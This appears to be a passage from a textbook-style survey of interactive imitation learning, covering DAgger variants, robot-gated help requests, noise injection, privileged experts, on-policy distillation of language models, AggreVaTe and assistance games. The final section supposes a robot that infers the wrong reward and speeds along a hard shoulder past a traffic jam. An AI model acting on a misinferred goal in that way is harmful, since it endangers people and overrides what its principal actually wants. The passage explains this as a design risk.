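Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and further behavioural cloning on a two-lane road, where the learner had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and then received up to five rounds of 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew, and the researchers suspect that the apparent lag in the controls had made the driver's labels worse.

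Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. In about a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They caution that this is too little driving for a firm statistical conclusion.

The human's decisions to take over are also useful data. HG-DAgger's learner consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their actions differ. The program records the doubt at every takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a warning threshold. In simulation, policies that started in states with doubt above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

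HG-DAgger has no labels for the states where the learner drives, so it can't measure ε, the error rate in DAgger's bound uTε, and small errors that the human tolerates never enter the training data. A long takeover can also lead to states the learner would not have reached. The method needs a person who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some fast-moving systems.

Some recent robot systems give the operator a control device that follows the robot's movements and transmits forces. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, this helps people make corrections close to the states the robot reaches on its own. The device restores some of the feedback that DAgger removes, but staying close to the robot's behaviour is demanding for the operator.

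### When the robot asks for help

It is impractical for one person to watch many robots constantly, so in robot-gated methods the robot's software determines when to call the human. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, and gives the expert control if so. EnsembleDAgger gives the expert control when several versions of the policy disagree too much.

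With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth whenever the estimate stays close to it. LazyDAgger therefore has a high threshold for calling the expert and a lower one for returning control. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) report that it switched control 60 percent less often than SafeDAgger on average across three simulated tasks. In a fabric-handling test on a real robot, it also switched 60 percent less often, and its success rate was 60 percent higher.

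Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that neither disagreement nor unfamiliarity is a reliable sign of danger. A robot arm moving through open air can stray from the expert's path without harm, while a small error can ruin a grasp the robot has practised many times. ThriftyDAgger therefore uses separate measures of novelty and risk:

1. Train several policies on random samples of the human's data. The *novelty* of a state is the variance of the actions they choose there.
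2. Train a model to estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for less. The *risk* is 1 minus this estimate.
3. Ask the human for a budget, such as 1 percent of steps. Set the two thresholds so that 1 percent of past states exceed each one.
4. Call the human when either measure exceeds its threshold.
5. Return control when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below its median for past states.
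6. After each run, retrain the policy on the human's actions and the risk model on all the data.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method started with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps. The cloned policy instead received extra demonstrations, roughly equal to the average amount of human input in the other methods. The table's counts of human input are averages over successful training runs.

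| Method | Interventions per run | Human actions per run | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger had the best success rate but used more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger. The extra data can't fully explain the higher success rate, because a version without the novelty measure used 35.1 human actions per run and succeeded only 49 times. The policy learns purely by imitating the human, so none of the gains come from reinforcement learning on the task. The risk model uses a reinforcement learning technique, but only to determine who has control.

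The budget limits how often the robot calls the human, but not how long each call lasts. Hoque and colleagues define the human's burden in a run as

C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, I is the number of human actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching, measured in steps. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if L is more than about 52 steps. It is less of a burden than HG-DAgger above about 38 steps, without counting the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching. Someone who has to leave other work may well lose that much time, but someone already watching the robot probably won't.

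A study with ten participants tested the first of these situations. Each participant supervised three simulated robots on the ring task while playing a memory card game between calls. In 350 steps, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots instead of playing cards, but the robots completed an average of only 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest human actions, so its advantage did not come from more human help.

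The method also worked on a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. A policy cloned from demonstrations failed all 15 tests. After 1,500 steps of interactive training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 and HG-DAgger's in 10. If the successful training runs are typical, the human supplied fewer than 400 actions during ThriftyDAgger's training, in addition to 1,381 in the original demonstrations.

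TubeDAgger replaces the learned warning model with a boundary computed before training. It uses the expert's runs to calculate a "tube", which gives, for each moment of the task, a region that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability. The expert takes over when the learner gets too close to the edge and hands back control once the state is well inside. The learner can therefore act differently from the expert as long as it stays away from the edge of the tube.

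Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) tested TubeDAgger on four simulated tasks, with trained controllers in place of human experts. It needed fewer switches than LazyDAgger before the learner solved each task. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper's two sets of counts disagree. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, one gives 84 switches against LazyDAgger's 536, and the other gives 30.5 against 316. TubeDAgger's final policies also earned less reward than LazyDAgger's on two of the four tasks, including about 10 percent less on Half Cheetah. The method requires knowing how far into the task the robot is, so a car held up at a red light could fall outside the tube even though it was safe.

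With any robot-gated method, a state that triggers no warning gets no label, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this gap. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) reports this danger in a method that requests labels only where randomly altered copies of the policy disagree. The method matched DAgger on Half Cheetah with a tenth of the labels, but sometimes the copies confidently agreed on a wrong action, and the program could then skip the label it needed and repeat the mistake. In another experiment, which started with no data, 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways, possibly for this reason. *Physical AI* warns that reducing interventions for robots in the physical world may save money, but withholding necessary help can make them less safe.

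### Noise in place of interruptions

DART avoids handovers. It adds noise to the controls during demonstrations, but the human steers throughout and can feel the effect of each correction.

The amount of noise should match the mistakes the learned policy will make. DART estimates it in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations with some initial noise, recording the command the human intended.
2. Train a policy on them and measure how its actions differ from the human's in the same states.
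3. Give the next round's noise the same pattern as these differences, and scale it to an estimate of the final policy's total error.

When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62 percent better than behaviour cloning on average. On the simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5 percent during training, whereas DAgger's policies earned 80 percent less than the supervisor.

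DART's guarantee is weaker than DAgger's because the learner never drives during data collection. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) restates the bound on the resulting mismatch as

T√(D/2),

where D is the KL divergence between the learner's runs and the noisy demonstrations. If the loss at each step is at most 1, this limits how much the learner's total loss on its own runs can exceed its loss on the demonstrations. With T = 100, even a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of 10. Random noise is also a poor imitation of systematic errors. A policy that always steers too little in a right-hand bend drifts left every time, while DART's noise pushes the car left and right equally often.

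Setting the noise also takes human time. DART needs a guess at the final policy's error, and if the guess is wrong, the human has to repeat the noisy demonstrations. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* adds the noise afterwards, so the human can demonstrate without disturbance. It collects human takeovers as HG-DAgger does, which means the human still has to interrupt the robot. It then uses a simulator to estimate how far the policy would stray from each recorded recovery, shifts the recorded states by random amounts of about that size, and computes a smooth path from each shifted state back to the human's route.

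The experiments used a planning program as the expert, so they don't show how well the method works with people. In a task where a flat, three-jointed arm had to reach a target among obstacles, HG-DAgger's success rate rose from 79.9 percent after one round to 87.3 percent after five. The added noise increased it by an average of 2.8 percentage points per round. In a harder task, a robot arm had to reach a lever in a cramped engine room. HG-DAgger succeeded about 58 percent of the time, no better than the original clone, because most failures were collisions within the first second and the takeovers provided little data about them. With added noise, the success rate was 69 percent after one round and 63 percent after two, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

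These extra labels come from a rule for returning to the recorded route, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to them. They could be wrong if an obstacle lies between the shifted state and the route. Too much noise also hurt performance as the policy improved. In the flat-arm task, the best noise level was much lower by the fourth round than in the first, and the highest levels made the policy less successful than HG-DAgger without noise.

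## When the expert is a program or a larger model

A program can label states without tiring and can choose a steering angle without feeling the car respond. The planner that labelled Mario's screens in 2011 was one such expert, and robot engineers have since used many others. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) taught a drone barrel rolls and loops by having it imitate a controller in simulation, with no human pilot and no risk to the drone. In *Crazyflow* (2026), a camera-guided policy flew a real drone to ten goals in a row after about 14 minutes of DAgger-style training.

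Engineers usually give the program *privileged information*, meaning facts that the finished robot won't have, such as its exact position or a complete map. This makes the program a good expert, but its labels may depend on facts the learner can't observe.

### Replacing a GPS receiver with a camera

In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a one-fifth-scale car to race round a dirt track about three metres wide. The expert was a model predictive controller. Fifty times a second, it estimated the car's position and speed, planned the next two seconds of driving, and carried out only the first action of the plan. It used a satellite receiver and motion sensors that together cost more than $6,000. The learner, a neural network, had to choose the steering and throttle directly from a camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost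 less than $500.

Training started with one minute of the controller's driving, or 3,000 samples. Three rounds of DAgger each added another minute, in which the controller drove for 60, 36 and then about 21 percent of the steps. For comparison, the researchers trained cloned policies on equal amounts of the controller's driving. Each policy then tried three times to drive for a minute.

| Training samples | Cloning: average speed | Cloning: share of the minute completed | DAgger: average speed | DAgger: share of the minute completed |
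|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% | – | – |
| 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% |
| 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 5.89 m/s | 100% |
| 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 6.07 m/s | 100% |

The controller averaged 6.05 m/s, so DAgger matched it after four minutes of data. The first clone finished only because it drove slowly. The later ones drove at full speed and crashed, in one case at a part of the track boundary that the controller had rarely approached. Each policy had only three attempts, but the difference is large and appears at every data size.

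The task suited DAgger in two ways. The controller replans from wherever the car is, so it can recover from most of the learner's mistakes. The learner's cheap sensors also provided most of the information the controller used. The camera shows where the car is on the track, and the wheel sensors measure its speed, which a single image can't show. A network without the wheel speeds imitated the controller less accurately.

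Easy access to labels doesn't guarantee progress, however. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's success rate rose from 73.6 to 94.0 percent over three rounds of DAgger while the expert supervised and flew part of the way. Without the expert, the first round's policy succeeded in 21.1 percent of test missions, the second's in 12.8 percent, and the third round's policies in at most 15.6 percent. The experiment doesn't establish why, but it shows that success rates measured while the expert shares control can be very misleading.

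### A prize behind one of two doors

Suppose a robot faces two closed doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one of them, chosen at random. Opening the wrong door ends the run with no reward. The robot can look through the keyholes first, which reduces its reward by 1. The expert is a program that can read the prize's location from the simulator, so it opens the correct door immediately and earns 10. The robot's best policy is to look and then open the correct door, which earns 9.

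A robot that imitates the expert earns 5 on average. In half of the training runs the label is "left" and in the other half it is "right", but the robot's camera image is the same in both. If the robot gives "left" a probability p, its average log loss is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = ½. The robot therefore learns to choose a door at random. If the label is a steering angle, −1 for the left door and 1 for the right, and the loss is the squared error, the result is worse. The best prediction is then 0, and the robot drives into the wall between the doors.

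More queries don't help because the labels are already correct. Ten labels might split six to four by chance, but a million will split almost evenly, so adding labels only brings p closer to ½. DAgger usually helps by collecting labels in states the expert never reached, but here the problem arises in the first state of every run. If the robot happened to look through the keyholes, it would learn from the expert's next label which door to open after looking. But the expert would never give "look" as a label, because it has no reason to look. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same obstacle, in which an expert with privileged information never demonstrates the exploration that the learner needs.

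DAgger's guarantee still holds in this example, but it is very weak. The best policy imitation can find disagrees with the expert half the time, and each disagreement adds a loss of 10, so the bound allows a loss of 5.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that perfect imitation averages the expert's action probabilities over all the states that look the same to the learner, weighting each state by how often it occurs in training. This assumes the learner can represent any policy that depends only on its own observations. *RAIL* (2026) points out that the lowest achievable loss is then above zero whenever the expert needs to tell apart states that look the same to the learner, and that the resulting errors can compound over a run.

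Averaging can produce a policy that is worse than doing nothing. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent faces four doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random, has a reward of 2, and the other two have a penalty of 2. The expert always opens the door with the reward of 2. Its imitator picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, although an agent that learned the code would earn 1 every time. Reinforcement learning after imitation works poorly here because the agent has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

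### When the past reveals what is hidden

The two-door robot gets only one attempt. If it could try repeatedly, its earlier results might reveal what the expert knows, and DAgger would then have an advantage over cloning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same for the whole run.

In one example, one of two levers is correct throughout a run. After each pull, a light shows whether the lever was correct, but it is wrong 20 percent of the time. The expert knows the correct lever and pulls it 95 percent of the time. The learner starts with no information, so it chooses a lever at random. It pulls the left one, and the light shows "wrong". The probability that left is correct is now 20 percent.

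A cloned policy arrives at a different figure because the expert made every earlier pull in its training data, which makes an earlier pull of the left lever strong evidence for left. That pull multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while the light divides them by 4, leaving odds of 4.75 to 1 in favour of left, or a probability of 83 percent. If the policy pulls left again and the light again shows "wrong", the probability rises to 96 percent, even though there is now more evidence against left. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*, and it also explains why the car keeps braking after it has just braked.

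In DAgger, the learner trains on runs in which it chose the levers itself, so its past choices carry no information about which lever is correct. It can learn to rely on the light alone, and its probability for left falls to 20 percent and then to about 6 percent.

In Swamy and colleagues' simulations with five levers, learning on the learner's own runs matched the expert whenever the light carried any information. Cloning matched it in some settings, but in others it repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right only about one time in five. Cloning worked in a wider range of settings when the expert was less reliable, because each pull then counted for less. By the arithmetic above, if the expert were right only 70 percent of the time, a pull of the left lever would multiply the odds by about 2.3, and the light would outweigh it.

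The history helps less if the hidden part of the state keeps changing. *To Distill or Decide?* compares DAgger with reinforcement learning on simulated walking and running robots that act on camera images. DAgger's expert had access to the exact position and speed of every joint, while reinforcement learning used only the images and the reward. When the robots' movements were fully predictable, DAgger produced the best policies on all three robots in less time. With random noise added to the motors, reinforcement learning did better, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Giving DAgger's learner more past images didn't help.

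The paper's theory models this as a sensor that gives the learner misleading readings with probability δ at each step. If movements are predictable, each new image narrows down the state, and with a long enough history the total loss is of order δ, regardless of the run's length. If the state keeps changing at random, old images soon become useless, and in the worst case the probability that the learner departs from the expert's behaviour during a run of T steps grows in proportion to Tδ. With δ = 0.001 and T = 100, ignoring constants, the total loss in the predictable case is about 0.001, and the worst-case probability of departure in the random case is about 0.1.

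### Designing an expert that the learner can follow

Engineers can also change the expert so that its choices depend less on information the learner can't see. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues did this in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) for a drone that flies through forests and ruined buildings. Their expert had a complete three-dimensional map and sampled 50,000 possible paths for each decision, which was far too slow to use in flight. But it planned only one second ahead, so that the learner would have a reasonable chance of predicting its choice from the onboard camera.

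The expert could often pass a tree equally well on either side, but the average of the two routes goes through the trunk. The researchers therefore trained the network to predict three paths that matched the expert's three best, along with a collision risk for each. A version that predicted a single path did worse.

Training used DAgger in 850 simulated environments and produced about 90,000 samples. The drone then flew in real forests and snowy mountains without further training. It had no crashes at 3 or 5 metres per second, completed 8 of 10 flights at 7 metres per second, and succeeded 60 percent of the time at 10 metres per second. Both failures at 7 metres per second happened because an obstacle came into view too late. The expert's map would have included the obstacle, so this is another case of the two-door problem, which predicting three paths can't solve.

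Another way to adapt the expert is to train it with more motor noise than the learner will face. *To Distill or Decide?* found that such experts often produced better learners than an expert trained with exactly the noise the learner would face. This is probably because noise forces the expert to act similarly in similar states, so the learner loses less by confusing them. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) explicitly trains the expert to be easier to imitate, by penalizing actions that the learner fails to reproduce.

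None of this is possible when the expert is fixed. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, instead trains a second policy to predict the expert's actions from the learner's observations. The learner imitates the expert where these predictions are good and learns from reward where they are poor, as they would be in front of the two doors. ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and simpler combinations of the two in their experiments, but it requires a reward, which DAgger doesn't. Walsman et al. (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, also use the environment's reward when following the expert isn't enough.

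### A larger model scores every token

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, because the small one is cheaper and faster to run. This is called *distillation*. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, treat it as an imitation problem:

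| | Driving with DAgger | Distillation on the student's own text |
|---|---|---|
| State | the car and its surroundings | the prompt and the text so far |
| Action | a steering angle | the next token |
| Horizon T | steps in a run | tokens in a response |
| Expert label | the angle the expert would choose | the teacher's probabilities for the next token |
| Old data | kept for every later round | usually discarded |

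The standard method at the time trained the student to predict each next token in a fixed set of texts generated by the teacher. This is behaviour cloning, so the student gets no training in continuing its own sentences, including those with mistakes.

In Lin and colleagues' method, ImitKD, the student generates some of the training texts, and the teacher supplies a label at every position. During training, the teacher only calculates its probabilities for existing text, which takes much less computation than generating text. After each small batch, the program updates the student and replaces the batch with new text, because a growing dataset would make each round take more computation than the last.

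This works only if the teacher can continue well from a bad beginning. To test this, Lin and colleagues had a strong translation model complete partial translations by a weak one. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations out of 100, the strong model scored 33.8 alone, the weak model 28.6, and the two together 31.4. The strong model therefore closed just over half of the 5.2-point gap. The remaining 2.4 points are the lasting loss from the weak model's beginnings, comparable to the recovery cost u in driving.

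Lin and colleagues also varied the label, which was either one correct token or the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The table gives BLEU scores for a small student translating German into English. The teacher scored 34.4 on the same task.

| Training text | One correct token | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| The teacher's translations | 32.0 | 33.1 |
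| Human translations mixed with the student's own | 33.3 | 33.7 |

The student did best when it trained partly on its own text, and the improvement was greatest for long sentences, as expected if errors compound. But when the teacher's labels were full probabilities, the advantage over training on the teacher's text fell from 1.3 points to 0.6. Much of the gain therefore comes from more informative labels, which can also be used with fixed text. In English-to-German translation, mixing the student's text with the teacher's helped more when there was less data, adding 0.4 points with 4.5 million training pairs and 1.5 points with one twenty-fifth as many.

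Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea to language models more generally in 2024 under the name *on-policy distillation*. According to *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), it has become an important part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on general text. It takes more compute than training on fixed text because the student must keep generating new responses. Reinforcement learning also requires new responses, but when it scores only the final answer, the student gets one signal per response instead of the one per token it would get from a teacher.

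### Two ways to measure the mismatch

DAgger's analysis counts wrong actions, whereas on-policy distillation usually measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If t(v) and s(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, the two common choices are

forward KL = Σ t(v) ln[t(v)/s(v)]

reverse KL = Σ s(v) ln[s(v)/t(v)].

Forward KL is large when the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, and reverse KL is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. A student too small to match the teacher's full distribution therefore tends to spread its probability widely under forward KL and concentrate it on a few good continuations under reverse KL.

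*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students trained with reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average in matched comparisons on mathematics. In one setting, however, their responses became much longer and their token choices much less varied.

Reverse KL has a further weakness when the student lacks a fact. Suppose the right digit is 8. The teacher assigns probability t = 0.98 to 8 and 0.02 to 0, while the student assigns s = 0.001 to 8 and 0.999 to 0. Both divergences are large, but training depends on how quickly they fall as the student's score for 8 rises. For forward KL this rate is t − s, or about 0.98. For reverse KL it includes the factor s(1 − s), which reduces it to about 0.01, so training hardly corrects the student's error.

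*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found errors that fit this account. The student had to recall a series of numbers, using each one in the next step. After training with reverse KL, it followed the procedure without error but got most of the held-out numbers wrong, such as giving 0135 for 8135. When it was trained with forward KL from the same teacher, it learned the right numbers. Reverse KL did better at teaching a procedure. When the teacher knew how to work through nested calculations, the student learned to do them in the right order.

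*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* reports that training stopped improving across several models and tasks while much of the loss remained, which its subtitle attributes to vanishing learning signals. It also lists causes that other researchers have proposed, including that the teacher's guidance can be unreliable on text the student has written. A driving controller can calculate a sensible correction from almost any position, but a teacher that is a language model has itself learned from examples, so a clumsy, half-finished argument may be as unfamiliar to it as the edge of the road is to a cloned driver.

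Hidden information causes trouble for language models as well. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trains language-model agents with feedback from an expert that has privileged information. According to its analysis, more information improves the expert's performance but makes the expert harder for the student to copy. As a compromise, the paper proposes an expert whose probabilities must stay close to those of a version without the extra information. In the two-door example, that version would look through the keyholes first, so the compromise labels would give looking some probability, which the privileged expert's labels never do.

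## Copying actions or learning the reward

DAgger learns which action the expert would choose, whether the expert is a person, a planning program or a larger model. A CIRL robot learns about the reward behind the human's choices. On a familiar road, both may lead to the same driving. They differ more when the expert drives badly, when the robot's body is unlike the expert's, or when the robot has to start work before it knows what the human wants.

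### Doing better than the expert

DAgger's bound, uTε, limits how much worse than the expert the learner can be, but training gives the learner no credit for doing better. If the expert brakes too early before every bend, training counts a policy that brakes at the right moment as wrong and pushes it back towards the expert's habit.

Training also counts every disagreement equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows the danger with the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is always "straight on", which is very easy to copy. Suppose one policy follows the road for 100 steps and makes five small mistakes, losing 1 point for each. Another drives over the edge at step 10, agrees with the expert from then on, and loses 1 point at each of the remaining 90 steps. DAgger would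 rate the second policy as the better imitator because it disagrees with the expert only once, while the first disagrees five times.

Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"), learns from the cost of actions. In each training run, the program picks a random step. The learned policy drives up to that step, the car tries some action there, and the expert drives the rest of the way. The program adds the state, the step, the action and the total cost from that point on to its earlier records, then uses them all to train the next policy to choose actions with low costs. In the cliff example, going over the edge now counts about 90 times as much as a small mistake.

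The analysis follows DAgger's, but it keeps the actual cost differences instead of replacing each one with its upper limit, u:

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ E[Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π*(s))].

The sum runs over the T steps, in the states that the learned policy π reaches. Q(s, a) is again the expected cost of taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. If the learner's action is better than the expert's, the difference is negative. Suppose early braking costs the expert 1 at each of ten bends. A policy that avoids this cost by braking later has ten terms of −1, so its total cost is 10 lower than the expert's.

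Ross and Bagnell's theorem is more cautious. After enough rounds, AggreVaTe finds a policy with

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε,

where ε now measures how much more the best candidate policy's actions cost, on average, than the best possible action in each state. The factor u disappears because the error is already a cost. The theorem itself promises only a policy nearly as good as the expert, but the equation above shows how the learner can do better. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) later adapted the method to neural networks.

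AggreVaTe finds only improvements that help even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose a shortcut starts with two unfamiliar turns, and the expert would turn back after the first. The first turn then looks like a waste of time, so AggreVaTe learns to avoid it, even though a policy that took both turns would arrive sooner.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than every candidate policy. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. Say the expert's cost is 10 on the narrow road and 20 on the safe one, while every candidate falls off the narrow road at a cost of 100. AggreVaTe still trains the policy to take the narrow road because it measures each road's cost as if the expert were driving.

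Their second method, NRPI (no-regret policy iteration), reverses the roles. The expert drives up to the random step and the learner finishes the run, so the recorded costs are the learner's own. With enough rounds, NRPI's guarantee applies to any candidate policy π′:

J(π) ≤ J(π′) + T · Q_max · D.

Here Q_max is the highest possible cost of the remaining steps, and D measures how much the states where the learner takes over differ from those that π′ would visit. If some candidate is better than the expert and D is zero, NRPI will find a policy at least as good as that candidate. But when T and Q_max are both 100, even a D of 0.01 allows an extra cost of 100, the maximum for any run. An expert who always takes the narrow road also gives the learner no practice on the safe one. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that no known method is guaranteed to find the right starting states.

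Collecting costs can also take many runs, because a whole run may produce a single cost estimate, whereas DAgger would get T labels from it. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe also needs a cost that the program can measure or the expert can estimate, while CIRL is meant for tasks where nobody has managed to write the cost down.

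A CIRL robot uses the human's behaviour as evidence about the reward, so it doesn't have to copy that behaviour. If it infers that a traveller wants to arrive early, it can plan a faster route than the traveller has ever driven. By definition, an optimal pair of human and robot policies is at least as good as the human working alone, provided the robot has the option of doing nothing. The human can still end up worse off if the robot infers the wrong reward.

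### Different bodies and abilities

A learner can copy an action only if it has a matching one of its own. A driver and a car's computer can set the same steering angle, but a person's arm movements don't transfer directly to a robot arm with fewer joints. Osa and colleagues cite earlier work that describes this correspondence between expert and learner as essential to designing an imitation system. With DAgger, the expert has to find a matching action for every label.

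Remote control is one solution, because the expert operates the robot's own body. Another is to copy the path and leave the controls to the robot. Osa and colleagues describe a model helicopter that learned the paths of acrobatic manoeuvres from a human pilot's flights. A separate method, iterative learning control, handled the helicopter's complicated dynamics.

A reward describes what the human wants to happen, so a robot can pursue it without copying the human's actions. The four-legged robot in the survey could choose its own footsteps once its designers had recovered a cost function for the terrain. In the paperclips-and-staples game, the robot can't make batches as small as the human's, but it can still infer what to produce from the human's choice.

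However, a robot inferring a reward has to separate what the person wants from what their body can do. Someone with a bad knee may always take the lift. A robot that infers a preference for lifts from this will wait for one even when it is alone and the stairs are quicker. Similarly, if a person never takes anything from a shelf they can't reach, that isn't evidence that they dislike what is on it.

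When an assistant works alongside a person, the most helpful action is often not the one the person would take next. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied this in a building game based on Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person has the plan. Both earn 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. The assistant learned to dig out a foundation after the person marked its outline. It also completed a roof while the person worked on another part of the house.

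This assistant did much better, with both simulated and real people, than one trained by imitation in stages modelled on the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning of chatbots. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The comparison does not include DAgger, so part of the advantage over imitation could come from practice in states the recorded examples did not cover.

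### Learning after training ends

DAgger's training produces a fixed policy. If passengers start asking for a smoother ride, engineers have to collect new labels and retrain it. A CIRL robot's policy takes account of everything the human has done so far, so its behaviour can change mid-task without retraining. A DAgger policy with a memory can also do some of this, as the example with the levers and the unreliable light showed. But it uses its observations only to predict the expert's action, and it won't gather information if the expert never does.

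*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways for a robot to use what it learns about a reward. In *reward learning*, one part of the system interacts with the human and estimates the reward, possibly as probabilities over different rewards. It passes this estimate to a second part, which acts to maximise the expected reward. In *assistance*, a single policy does both jobs. Like Fern and colleagues' assistant, it treats the human as part of its environment. It learns about θ whenever that would help it act better.

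Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to assistance with two restrictions. The problem must have two phases, so that the robot gets no more information from the human once it starts work. The problem must also be communicative, meaning roughly that the human's actions only provide information and don't help carry out the task. An assistant can therefore do anything a reward learner can by asking all its questions before it starts work, but it can also ask questions later, which a reward learner can't.

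The difference affects how a robot plans. In Shah and colleagues' main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A robot acting as an assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

Suppose Alice will be home in 40 minutes, the crust takes 40 minutes, and filling and baking take another hour. The assistant makes the crust while Alice is out, asks her which pie she wants, and serves it after 100 minutes. A reward learner can start immediately and guess, with a one in three chance of being right, or wait for Alice and serve the pie after 140 minutes. It can't plan to make the crust first and ask later, because it can't ask questions in its second phase.

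An assistant can also ask only the questions that matter for its task. In an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Shah imagined a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It sensibly asks when the owner likes to eat dinner, but also what colour they would paint the house and where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers would reveal something about θ, though the last two will probably never affect what the robot does.

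An assistant can weigh the annoyance of a question against the chance that it will use the answer. Suppose the annoyance counts as 0.5, and knowing the answer would be worth 20 if the house needed painting. If the chance of that is 1 percent, the expected benefit is 0.2, so the robot doesn't ask. When the owner orders paint, the chance rises to nearly 100 percent and the expected benefit to nearly 20, so the robot asks. The designer of a reward learner could give it a list of likely situations, but would have to predict them all before the robot started work. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the same advantage for an assistant that learns about a person's biases as well as their reward.

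The last benefit is that an assistant can learn from what people do for their own purposes, without asking them anything. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) tested this on a grid with two kinds of objects. One program, the principal, was given the kind to collect, and another, the assistant, had to infer it from the principal's movements or lack of movement. The trained assistant earned nearly all of the pair's reward in one experiment and 1.9 out of 4.7 in another. Since the principal was also a program, these results don't show how well the assistant would interpret a person.

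The Minecraft assistant learned from people in this way. In one case it built the walls of a house too high, and the player broke one of the extra blocks. The assistant inferred the correct height and removed the rest itself. In plain DAgger, the same correction would be added to the dataset as a label and would not affect the assistant's behavior until the next round of training.

Learning during the task doesn't by itself handle changing preferences. In the standard game, θ is fixed, so a robot may treat last month's behaviour as being as good evidence as today's of what the person wants now. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the preference can change from round to round.

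### Pursuing the wrong reward

A robot that plans for an inferred reward may choose actions that no person has taken. It can surpass its teacher this way, but this is also the main danger if the reward is wrong. Suppose a robot infers from a commuter's driving that shorter journeys are better, but has never seen the commuter in a traffic jam. In its first jam, it may speed past the queue on the hard shoulder, and better planning and steering would only make it more likely to succeed in doing so. A DAgger policy whose expert had labelled traffic jams would wait in the queue.

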